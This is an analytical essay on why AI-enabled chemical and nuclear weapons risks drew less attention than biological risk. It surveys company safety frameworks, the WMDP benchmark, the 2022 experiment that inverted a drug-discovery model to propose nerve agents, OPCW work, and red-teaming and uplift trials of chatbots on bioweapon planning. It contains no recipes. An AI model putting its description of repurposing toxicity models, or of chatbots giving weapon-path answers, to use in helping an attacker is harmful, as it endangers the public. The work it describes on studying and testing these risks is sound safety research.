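# Why AI-enabled chemical and nuclear risks drew less attention than biological risk

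## How unequal the attention has been, and three possible explanations

Governments often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have tested whether those models could help someone make such weapons. Most of this work concerns biology, especially germs that could start a pandemic. Chemical weapons get much less attention, measured by money, staff, tests, published research, policy text and public statements, and nuclear weapons mostly get less still. One of the best-known early demonstrations of AI weapons misuse was chemical. In 2022 a drug-discovery model generated designs for nerve agents, which might have led an observer at the time to expect more attention to chemical weapons.

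### The weapons, and two nuclear questions

A chemical weapon is a toxic substance, made from industrial chemicals, that harms people who touch it or breathe it in. It does not multiply, so an attacker who wants more victims needs more of the substance and a way to deliver it. States have produced thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, and a few non-state groups have made small amounts.

A biological weapon is a living agent, such as a bacterium or a virus, or a toxin that a living thing produces. Living agents multiply, so a small sample can become a large one. Some, such as the smallpox and influenza viruses, also pass from person to person, so an attack can keep spreading without further action by the attacker. Anthrax in practice does not, so an anthrax release is closer in reach to a chemical attack than to a pandemic.

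Specialists disagree about how hard biological weapons are to make. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, cites specialists who think the need for equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still stops most novices.

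A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only states have built the industrial facilities needed to produce either, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. One bomb can destroy the centre of a city, and its fallout can drift a long way. But radiation sickness is not contagious, so nuclear weapons could kill as many people as a bad pandemic only in a war.

"AI and nuclear weapons" can refer to two largely separate risks. A model might help a state or a group acquire a bomb. AI might also affect a state's decision to use the bombs it already has, through nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect attacks and to decide on and order nuclear use. A company can test its chatbot for help with acquisition much as it tests for help with a virus. It has far less to test in the second case, where the user is a government and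 the failure might be a false warning or bad advice in a crisis. AI companies use "CBRN" in their policies to mean acquisition and use by someone seeking a weapon, so a count of those policies leaves out nuclear command and control.

### How large the gap is

The easiest thing to count is safety frameworks, the policies in which companies publish which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the threats that each of twelve frameworks covered in December 2025. Eleven of the twelve name biological weapons, nine name chemical weapons and six name nuclear weapons. The one company without a biological entry is Cohere. (A slightly earlier review of the same collection, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025),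 found at least some reference to biological risk in every framework, but a passing reference is a lower bar than a listed threat.)

These figures overstate the attention given to chemical weapons. Every framework that names chemical weapons also names biological ones, while two companies, Magic and G42, name only biological ones. No framework lists chemical weapons as a separate threat. In six of the nine they appear only as part of CBRN, and in the other three (OpenAI, Meta and Naver) they share an entry with biological weapons. Nuclear weapons appear only as part of CBRN.

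Companies that put chemical and biological risks under one heading often seem to put more effort into the biological ones. Meta's framework lists three outcomes to prevent under "Chemical & Biological". Both high-impact outcomes are biological, and chemical weapons appear only in the outcome about medium-impact weapons. METR itself quotes the companies' CBRN thresholds under the heading "Biological Weapons Assistance". The stronger protections that Anthropic switched on for its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 covered CBRN weapons in general, but Anthropic explained that biological weapons had been a major initial focus of both the tests and the safeguards. So nine out of twelve is best read as an upper limit on how many companies gave chemical weapons serious attention.

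The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published and updated fuller versions of their frameworks since METR's count. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR counted set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards, for CBRN weapons. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and gives no reason for dropping radiological and nuclear weapons. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. It explicitly includes chemical weapons, but it is hard to think of one with consequences that severe.

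The gap is wider in research benchmarks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could be useful to an attacker. Of its 4,157 questions, 2,225 concern cyberattacks, 1,520 biology and 412 chemistry. (Another release has 3,668 questions.) The test has no nuclear category. Biology has nearly four times as many questions as chemistry, but question counts are only a rough guide to attention, since some fields may yield more questions that are safe to publish.

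The team also treated the two fields differently in its experiments. It built the benchmark partly to test "unlearning", altering a model so that it loses hazardous knowledge but keeps the rest. On one model, unlearning cut accuracy on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would score 25%. Li and colleagues did not target chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. Accuracy on the chemistry questions fell only from 54.4% to 50.2%.

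WMDP is now mainly of historical interest because it tests recall, and companies have moved on to tests that are closer to practical work. The ones that Anthropic described in 2025 are all biological. One is VCT, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed to test troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Others are uplift trials, which measure how much more people can do with an AI model than with only the internet or similar tools. In one set of trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with the internet alone. A pilot in a real laboratory, in which eight people carried out basic procedures, found no uplift. Anthropic then joined other companies in sponsoring a larger laboratory study, together with a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics.

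The *International AI Safety Report* has a seven-page joint section on biological and chemical risks and no section on nuclear weapons. The report's scope may partly explain this, since it covers only risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI. But the joint section also gives more attention to biology. Its diagram of weapon development shows a biological weapon, its chart of specialised AI tools counts biological tools, and the chemical experiment of 2022 gets one sentence. The physical countermeasures it describes, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and developing antivirals, all work against disease. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, writing that chemical risk evaluations "have received relatively less attention" than biological ones.

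The evidence on funding is thin and doesn't show how spending compares across biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is among the largest funders of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, but this total is not divided by weapon. Its grants database has a category for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, with entries such as $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and $3.43 million for a SecureBio project. In 2026 it invited new biosecurity proposals, partly because AI could lower the barriers to novel biological weapons. People who want to work on AI and pandemics therefore have an established place to apply for funding.

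Some specialists think the imbalance has become dangerous. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, complain that the field has fixated on a lone terrorist with a virus. They argue that tests for pandemic risk cannot replace tests for other weapons because the technical steps differ. Their list of neglected threats includes biological agents that do not spread from person to person. If they are right, the divide in attention is between pandemics and all other threats, rather than between biology and chemistry.

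### Three explanations and what they predict

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic communities" for the networks of experts that governments rely on when they face a technical problem they do not understand. Members of such a network have recognised expertise, agree about what causes the problem and how to check claims about it, and want broadly the same policy. Haas argued that besides answering officials' questions, these experts shape what officials take the problem to be.

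One possible explanation is that biosecurity specialists were organised, funded and in touch with AI companies early on, while specialists in other weapons were not. SecureBio offers some evidence for this. Its staff helped to write WMDP, it designed the virology test that companies now use, and it receives biosecurity grants. None of the many institutions behind WMDP is devoted to chemical weapons. If this explanation is right, attention should rise after specialists gain access to decision-makers, even when the evidence of danger has not changed. Companies' tests should also resemble methods that those specialists already used. A field with many experts but few ties to AI companies, as the nuclear field might be, should be neglected. The explanation would be weaker if companies took up a risk that no such group had pressed on them.

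A simpler explanation is that pandemics could do more harm. Anthropic says it focuses on biological risk partly because a virus could spread far beyond the first target, while other weapons have more local effects. Companies also often cite severity when they rank the risks. Worst-case harm alone can't explain the difference in attention, though, because nuclear war belongs near the top of any ranking of worst cases, and nuclear weapons are at the bottom of the counts above.

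Defenders of this explanation can repair it by considering only the harm that AI would add. Better information may add little where the main obstacle is getting uranium or plutonium, whereas Anthropic argues that cheaper materials and equipment have made know-how a larger share of the obstacle to a biological attack. The repaired explanation predicts that agents that spread will get much more attention than agents that do not, even within biology. WMDP fits this prediction because it concentrates on transmissible agents and includes only some material on agents like anthrax. A community of experts that had formed around pandemics would have the same focus, which is one reason the two explanations are hard to separate. The repaired explanation also predicts that companies will change their priorities when estimates of harm or uplift change, not only when they meet new advisers.

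Another possible explanation is that biological risk is more tractable, meaning that extra effort can be expected to do more to measure or reduce it. DNA screening gives biosecurity a checkpoint at which to stop an attacker, and funders and officials like to have something specific to fund. But the difference in tractability is less clear than this suggests. Bengio and colleagues point out that research on AI and weapons may break national security law or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often study harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria or making pharmaceuticals. Both fields face these legal limits and can use such substitutes, so the limits alone cannot explain why biology got more tests.

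Secrecy may matter more, especially for nuclear weapons, where a company can hardly write a good test without a government's help. Hersman and Nelson make a similar point about threats in general, noting that companies lack classified information and governments lack the companies' data. If tractability drives attention, attention should rise sharply when such an obstacle is removed, even if the danger hasn't changed. Evidence that usable chemical tests had been available for years without anyone running them would count against this explanation. Attention may also increase tractability, since biology may be easier to study partly because people have already paid to make it so, as SecureBio's virology test illustrates. The only way to tell is to check whether the attention or the tractability came first.

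John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines when and how health and transport issues came to the attention of the US federal government. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. Officials notice problems, often after a crisis. Specialists develop proposals, and those that seem workable survive. Politics changes with elections and the public mood. An issue gets its chance when someone joins the streams during a short opening, which Kingdon called a policy window.

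The three explanations fit Kingdon's account fairly well. Great harm makes a problem hard to ignore, tractability keeps a proposal under consideration, and well-placed experts can connect the problem to the proposal. His account suggests that none of these is enough alone. After COVID-19, officials already saw pandemics as a serious problem, and biosecurity specialists had proposals ready. A frightening demonstration in another field would probably get some headlines but little lasting attention if there were no proposal ready and nobody to take the issue to government.

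## The 2022 experiment in which a drug-discovery model proposed nerve agents

In March 2022 the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a commentary about an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses machine learning to look for new drugs. The company's researchers had their software search for poisons instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules with high predicted toxicity, including VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents ever made.

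News outlets around the world covered the story, and the team briefed the White House within weeks. In Kingdon's terms, the team had found an alarming problem and taken it to government. Yet the experiment led to few tests of whether general-purpose AI models could help people make chemical weapons.

### An invitation from a Swiss government laboratory

The idea for the experiment came from arms control specialists. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps run a conference every two years on science that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that the organisers choose speakers for what their research could mean for the treaties. The speakers then have to consider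 what harm their work could do, which many have never thought about.

For the 2021 conference the organisers invited Sean Ekins, the drug company's chief executive. Ekins (2024), in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, a seminar for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), showed the e-mail he had sent to his colleague Fabio Urbina about two weeks before the conference. He needed examples of misuse for his talk, was open to ideas, and wondered about starting from VX. The company already had a project, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, on how the human body processes pesticides and nerve agents. (Ekins dated the invitation to 2021. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* puts it in 2020.)

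The researchers had worked on nerve agents, yet they wrote afterwards that they had been naive about misuse and had no training in thinking about it. Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, discussed this admission and argued that the questions scientists ask depend as much on institutional culture, economics and politics as on the science. The experiment fits that view well, because the company already had the software and some knowledge of nerve agents but combined them only when an arms control laboratory asked it to give a talk.

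Two more authors joined after the conference to help write the commentary. Filippa Lentzos is a social scientist at King's College London who studies biological threats, and Cédric Invernizzi is an arms control expert at Spiez Laboratory.

### How the software found the molecules

Software of this kind has two main parts. A generator, which has learned what plausible molecules look like from a large collection of mostly drug-like compounds, proposes new ones. Scoring models then estimate the properties of each proposal, using patterns in past measurements. One might estimate how strongly a molecule acts on a chosen target in the body, and another how poisonous it is. The software combines these estimates into a single score and adjusts the generator to propose more molecules like those that scored well. After many rounds, most of its proposals score highly.

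A search for medicines normally rewards activity against the target and penalises toxicity. For the experiment, Urbina and Ekins rewarded both. They also steered the search towards compounds like VX to keep the range of possibilities manageable. Urbina told Scientific American that the rest "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The change was easy because the information a model uses to predict toxicity and protect patients is also useful to a poisoner.

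The 40,000 molecules were those that scored above a threshold the team chose, so a stricter threshold would have produced fewer. They included VX, several other known nerve agents and many structures the researchers did not recognise. The software predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX.

The search produced known chemical weapons even though the training data contained no nerve agents, which is some evidence that the scoring models were roughly right. But the team had aimed the search at molecules similar to VX, so finding VX is less surprising than the headlines suggested.

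The new molecules are harder to judge because they were quite unlike the pesticides, pollutants and drugs that the toxicity model had mainly learned from. The researchers presented this difference as a striking result, but it is also a reason to doubt the predictions, since such models tend to be least reliable on compounds unlike those they learned from. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar warning from Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT. He told a workshop in June 2022 that computed properties are only predictions, and that users should always ask which compounds a model is valid for.

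Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the team did not examine how easy they would be to make. The published commentary left out details of the method. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line and decided to go no further. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat. Because they stopped there, the experiment did not show whether the new molecules were as toxic as predicted, or whether anyone could use them as weapons.

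### Whether it was a wake-up call

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", the paper reporting the experiment, said it should be a wake-up call for people who use AI to discover drugs. Similar software and data were publicly available, and hundreds of companies were doing comparable work with little or no thought about misuse. The paper argued that machine learning had greatly lowered the technical barrier, although an attacker would still need some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author, hoped that the work would be a "springboard for policy development".

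Several chemists and weapons specialists were less worried. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who blogs about the drug industry, told The Japan Times (2022) that making and testing new agents was probably not worth the trouble for an attacker. Brackmann and colleagues, who include Invernizzi, agreed that the experiment was a wake-up call but wanted it put in context. Citing Marc-Michael Blum's reply, "No chemical killer AI (yet)", they noted that traditional agents are easier to use than new ones because people already know how to make them.

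*AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, an Asimov Press essay by the medical researcher Chris Bassil, compares AI-designed poisons with medicines. A promising molecule has to be stable, and someone has to find the raw materials and manufacture it. These obstacles help explain why AI had not yet produced miracle drugs, and Bassil expected them to hold back AI-designed poisons too, at least in the near term. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because many drug candidates fail for being unsafe, which is not a problem for someone designing a poison.

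Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, objected more generally that past programmes had repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software before someone had shown that it made weapons easier to develop.

The critics have the stronger argument on one narrow point, which is that the experiment did not bring anyone closer to a usable weapon. People who want to kill with chemicals already have many known agents to choose from, and the experiment did not help with making or delivering them.

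New agents might matter more to a state that wanted to avoid detection, since inspectors and customs officers work largely from lists of known chemicals. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, warns that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may fall outside current controls. But Ekins told the CISA seminar that the treaty's lists already covered all the compounds in this experiment, so it is not a good example of that danger.

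Ekins and his co-authors also worried more broadly that many research groups build AI tools that someone could use for harm, and that hardly any of those groups had thought about it. The critics did not really answer this concern. Ekins contrasted the experiment with earlier controversies over dangerous research, such as the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. In those cases scientists had physically made something in a laboratory with safety rules, whereas his company had needed only a computer.

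### Briefings, follow-up papers and a drift towards biology

The experiment was well publicised, and officials heard about it directly. In 2024 Ekins listed coverage by the BBC, *The Economist*, the *Financial Times* and *The Washington Post*. According to the same list, the team spoke to White House science and national security staff in March 2022, the month of publication. In June Ekins addressed the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Talks to a US defence agency, a national laboratory and a G7 group followed, and in 2023 he presented the work in Brazil on behalf of the US State Department.

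The White House therefore heard about AI and chemical weapons in the year before biosecurity specialists briefed it on AI and pandemics. This counts against the idea that access to officials explains the difference in attention, because Ekins got access quickly.

He had no organisation whose main job was to press the issue. His company sells software and research services and develops treatments for rare diseases. Biosecurity groups such as SecureBio, by contrast, could spend years on a single problem with grants for that purpose.

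The team's proposals may also have been hard for officials to act on. The team replied to the debate in *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) and returned to the subject in *AI in drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2023). Another paper that year made ten recommendations, which Ekins presented again at the CISA seminar in July 2024. They included ethics training for computing students, more awareness among company scientists, waiting lists for powerful software, and statements in publications about possible misuse. One was a broad call for regulation of software in industry and universities. None was for a standard test of what an AI model could do for someone seeking a chemical weapon.

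Writers on AI policy soon adopted the experiment as an example. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, used it to show that AI for drug discovery could have malicious uses alongside its benefits. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), an influential paper by a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, cites it as showing that AI could lower barriers to chemical weapons. Sandbrink argues in the next sentence that the added harm will be limited, because chemicals do not spread from person to person, and devotes the rest of the paper to biology.

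*Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), a Future of Life Institute brief for US policymakers, groups the two kinds of weapon together, as several company policies do. The institute published separate work on nuclear weapons.

Even the people behind the experiment moved towards biology. In April 2022 Ekins was invited to a seminar on the ethics of preventing global biological catastrophes. In 2023 he, Lentzos and Invernizzi wrote two articles with another Spiez scientist about the misuse of AI that designs proteins. This was a reasonable step because some proteins are toxins and both treaties cover toxins. It also meant that some of the few people known for work on AI and chemical weapons now spent part of their time on biological weapons.

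### The treaty organisation and its interest in AI

Chemical weapons already had an international inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and had 193 member states by 2022. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including one that nobody has made before. It also lists specific chemicals in three schedules that guide inspections. By 2022, the OPCW had verified the destruction of more than 99% of the stockpiles that states had declared. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable verification system.

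The convention also provides for a board of scientists to advise the OPCW on new technology. According to the OPCW advisers, the board was following the growth of chemical databases by 2012, discussed AI at a workshop in 2017, and covered it in part of a section of a 2018 report to member states. Chemical weapons specialists had therefore noticed AI well before the experiment.

In June 2022, three months after the commentary appeared, the board held a workshop on AI in chemistry with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. Ekins was the first invited speaker. The other talks covered subjects such as pesticides, automated reactors and the environmental effects of AI in industry. Coley, the last speaker, called the potential for misuse obvious but said it "should not be overblown". He added that software for planning how to make molecules worked well for compounds resembling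 medicines but poorly for nerve agents. Saeed and colleagues ended their account by recommending more awareness of misuse, perhaps tighter security around software, and a focus on positive applications.

In its next report to member states, in 2023, the board advised the OPCW to watch AI closely for both risks and opportunities. A year later the OPCW held a meeting with ten outside experts. AiXist (2025), a group of non-governmental organisations concerned with AI and existential risk, records that IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part, so the OPCW was in touch with at least one leading AI developer by April 2024. But AiXist says the meeting was about how AI affects the OPCW's own tasks of verification, analysis and assistance.

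That July, OPCW (2024) launched a €260,000 research challenge with a similar purpose, asking scientists to propose AI systems that could improve the organisation's own work. In October 2024, 190 people from 46 member states attended a conference in Morocco on AI and the convention. The OPCW then set up a working group of 15 experts, which spent 2025 studying AI and reported in March 2026.

Making a chemical weapon has always required practical experience, materials and equipment, and the working group warned that AI was beginning to reduce the need for some of that experience. The group was also concerned about automated laboratories that people can use remotely, because investigators have traditionally looked for purchases of chemicals and equipment, among other signs.

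Still, at least nine of the group's 16 recommendations are about how the OPCW or its member states could use AI, for example to process declarations, train inspectors or identify chemicals. On misuse, the group recommended that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell chemical design software, talk to them about the convention, and draw up warning signs for national authorities. It did not recommend testing general-purpose models for help with chemical weapons, although its report mentions the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and the fear that such models could make chemical weapons easier to design.

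Four years after the experiment, the group of chemical weapons specialists suggested in its report that vendors of chemical design software might test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The group took the idea from a biosecurity study of biological models, which it thought might also be relevant to chemistry.

Interest kept growing in 2026. Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026) reports that in June the OPCW's annual workshop in South Korea focused on AI for the first time. In September, China hosted a four-day workshop in Hangzhou on AI for chemical safety and security. People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) quotes a Chinese vice-minister who offered to develop AI tools useful for the ban on chemical weapons and to help developing countries close gaps in digital skills.

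### Why few tests of general-purpose models followed

Timing is part of the answer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the commentary, and regular testing of chatbots for weapons risks began later still. Before then, hardly anyone could have turned the experiment into a test of a chatbot. The commentary cited GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, as a good example because OpenAI had used a waiting list and monitoring to prevent abuse.

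Timing can explain a delay, but not why attention stayed low after chatbots arrived. At least one organisation saw the connection early. Ekins described a request, apparently from 2022, to help test an AI model in a particular area, identify the risks and suggest how to measure its abilities. He kept both the organisation and the area confidential, so the request may not have concerned chemical weapons. Still, it suggests that people who wanted to test language models knew to contact him.

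The type of model also mattered. Urbina and Ekins had used a specialised program that produces chemical structures and needs a user who can code and interpret the results, whereas a chatbot gives explanations and advice in ordinary language. Anyone who tried to repeat the 2022 experiment on an early chatbot would have found little cause for concern. Ekins told the CISA audience that ChatGPT could not predict what a molecule would do in the body and that its information on making chemicals was too generic.

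Critics of the experiment had said that making and delivering an agent was the hard part. This was a good reason to worry less about molecule generators, but it was also a reason to test chatbots. A chatbot that could explain procedures and help with mistakes might help someone make and deliver an agent, which was more worrying than a chatbot inventing molecules. Few people seem to have concluded from the objection that chatbots should be tested.

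Biology researchers did test chatbots, and their uplift trials tested much the same objection. The biosecurity researcher Sandbrink had distinguished chatbots, which might make existing weapons accessible to more people, from biological design tools, which might make the worst weapons more harmful. He cited an exercise in which students with no scientific training had already used chatbots to look into pandemic viruses. The specialised nature of the 2022 model therefore does not fully explain the lack of chemical tests, since biology also had specialised models and its researchers still went on to test chatbots.

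The make-up of the chemical weapons community probably explains more. Saeed and colleagues list 30 participants in the June 2022 workshop. Most came from universities, government research bodies and scientific institutes, and at least five came from defence or military research centres. One came from the chemical company BASF. Only one participant, from Microsoft, worked for a large technology company, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The participants were suited to advising a treaty organisation and writing a code of ethics for chemists, which they did, but they had less reason to know the people who were about to start testing chatbots.

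The OPCW's advisers acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that the organisation's core expertise is in chemistry while many important advances in AI happen elsewhere. They also noted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Its members are states, and it cannot require an AI company to test a model.

Chemical weapons specialists were organised, had official standing and had been following AI for years, but they lacked a close connection to AI companies. Having a treaty organisation may have worked against them, because chemists worried about AI could take their concerns there instead of to AI companies. Brackmann and colleagues point out that the biological treaty had no effective process for reviewing new science. Biosecurity specialists may therefore have had more reason to approach companies and private funders directly, although the difference in funding alone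 could have produced the same pattern.

The amount of potential harm also mattered. Sandbrink set chemical weapons aside in one sentence, and his point about transmission is correct but limited. He worked in biosecurity, though, so we can't tell from his paper whether the argument from harm would have persuaded people with no prior interest in biology. The experiment provides less evidence about tractability. Researchers could not safely make the molecules to test their toxicity, but they could still have tested chatbots on harmless substitute tasks.

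AI companies later ran some chemical tests of their models. Demand for chemical expertise has grown since 2022, but the supply may be shrinking. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz warned in October 2026 that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, putting critical work at risk.

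## The 2023 White House briefing on AI and pandemics, and the experts behind it

In April 2023, thirteen months after the nerve agent paper appeared, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, briefed officials on what AI could teach people about dangerous viruses. They met in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing of the White House. Casagrande brought a small black box holding a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and he said a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

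Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described the visit more than a year later. Bloomberg's podcast on the same story, *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), gives the April date and describes the officials as alarmed. Hersman and Nelson begin their complaint about the focus on pandemics by describing the same visit.

Accounts differ on who questioned the chatbot. Bloomberg Law reports that it gave the recipe to Casagrande. In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, the New York Times reporter Dance writes that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, asked ChatGPT for help, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed them in a box. A colleague, presumably Casagrande, then took the box to the White House.

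Esvelt had warned about synthetic biology for years and could tell a good answer from a bad one. If he asked the questions, the demonstration showed that an expert could get accurate instructions from a chatbot and obtain the ingredients, but not that a novice could do the same or that the chatbot offered more than a library or a search engine. Like the 2022 demonstration, it also stopped before the hardest part, which was assembling the ingredients.

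### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, six months after the briefing. The order covered CBRN threats as a group but focused particularly on biological weapons. According to CSET, its sections on testing models, what companies must report to the government, and security reviews of federal data singled out models that could help people develop, acquire or use biological weapons. It also included measures on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which CSET thought might surprise people in an order about AI.

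The briefing may well have contributed to this, since the dates fit, the officials were reportedly alarmed, and biology got a prominent place. But officials were hearing the same warning from others. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified about AI and biological threats before a Senate panel. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Anthropic had raised the matter at a UN Security Council meeting earlier that month, and that seven AI companies had just made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. These warnings were not fully independent of the briefing, because Anthropic was by then working with Casagrande's firm.

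The DNA measures also had an older history. Companies that make synthetic DNA had for years used a shared protocol to screen orders and customers, and biosecurity specialists had long wanted the government to make screening more widespread. The fear of chatbots gave the specialists a new reason to propose it. Kingdon described this kind of match between a problem and a waiting proposal. People outside the government cannot tell whether the order would have looked different without the test tubes.

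President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had built up a biological security team of as many as 30 people, but staffing cuts early in Trump's second term depleted it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by August 2026 the White House was again strengthening its defences against biological attacks, partly because officials feared what AI could do.

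The White House also returned to DNA screening. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026 that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The 2023 order had used federal funding to promote screening too. Official interest in AI and biology therefore continued after the president changed, the order ended and many of the people who had worked on it left.

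### The specialists and their employers

Casagrande was the executive chair of Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that had advised government and business on biosafety and biosecurity for about two decades. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health commissioned the firm to weigh the risks and benefits of research that can make pathogens more dangerous, a project that Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* highlights. Gryphon was therefore already being paid to turn arguments about dangerous biology into assessments that officials could use.

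AI companies became customers for the same service. In his statement to a Senate forum on AI, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) explained that Anthropic had approached Gryphon to red-team its models. The firm had been working with AI developers since February 2023, two months before the briefing. Its staff, who included virologists and microbiologists, wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon. Because a chatbot's answers vary, they asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time.

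Gryphon also tried to measure how fast the models were improving. The developers supplied versions that imitated models from several months or a year earlier, and the team asked them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that models able to give real help might arrive within another year.

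Anthropic then hired Gryphon again to work out which kinds of biological misuse its models should be trained to refuse. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts and produced scenarios that went well beyond weapons, including the collapse of an ecosystem. So the specialists Anthropic consulted tested its models and also helped decide what counted as a danger. Anthropic had invited the kind of influence that Haas described expert groups having on governments.

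Gryphon Scientific kept its government clients while it did this. In a 2023 pitch to IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, it advertised its experience with both government bodies and companies developing language models. The specialists also met regularly, including in November 2023, a month after the executive order, when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) held a meeting on what US law might require of companies whose AI could be misused in biology. Staff from Gryphon, MIT and the research organisation RAND attended.

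The consulting firm Deloitte announced in April 2024 that it had acquired substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join it. In 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with only eight to ten participants in each group. Anthropic described the graders as biodefence experts, and Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) identifies them as Deloitte's. Some of the graders were probably former Gryphon staff, since Deloitte had bought the firm for this kind of expertise.

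This continuity is useful because few people can judge such plans. But it also means that much of the evidence on biological risk passed through a small group, some of whom had warned about the risk before anyone had measured it. Their grading may still be right, but independent replication would be more valuable here than in a larger field.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, relies largely on grants. The AI Safety Fund, a grant programme backed by AI companies and philanthropists, supported its virology test, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum described the test as having 322 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, many of them the kind a researcher would ask about a photograph. The research group Epoch AI lists it among the three most common benchmarks in the biological testing that AI companies report.

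Models have long since outscored experts on SecureBio's virology test. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports that the company's Mythos Preview model scored 57%, compared with 22% for human experts. Developers were still using SecureBio's tests in November 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a text-only part of the virology test and for another SecureBio test on human pathogens. Beam answered 61% of the pathogen questions correctly, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert.

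A company can infer from a high score that the model knows things a virologist would find useful, but not what a beginner could do with them. Casagrande had made the same point about his own red teaming in 2023, when he called the lack of large comparisons between people with and without AI a major shortcoming.

### Early comparisons found little uplift

RAND ran one of the first such comparisons with Gryphon. It asked small teams to plan a biological attack on paper, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. Casagrande told the Senate forum that the teams with a chatbot did significantly better on the operational part of the plan but no better on the science. He called the result preliminary because there were few teams.

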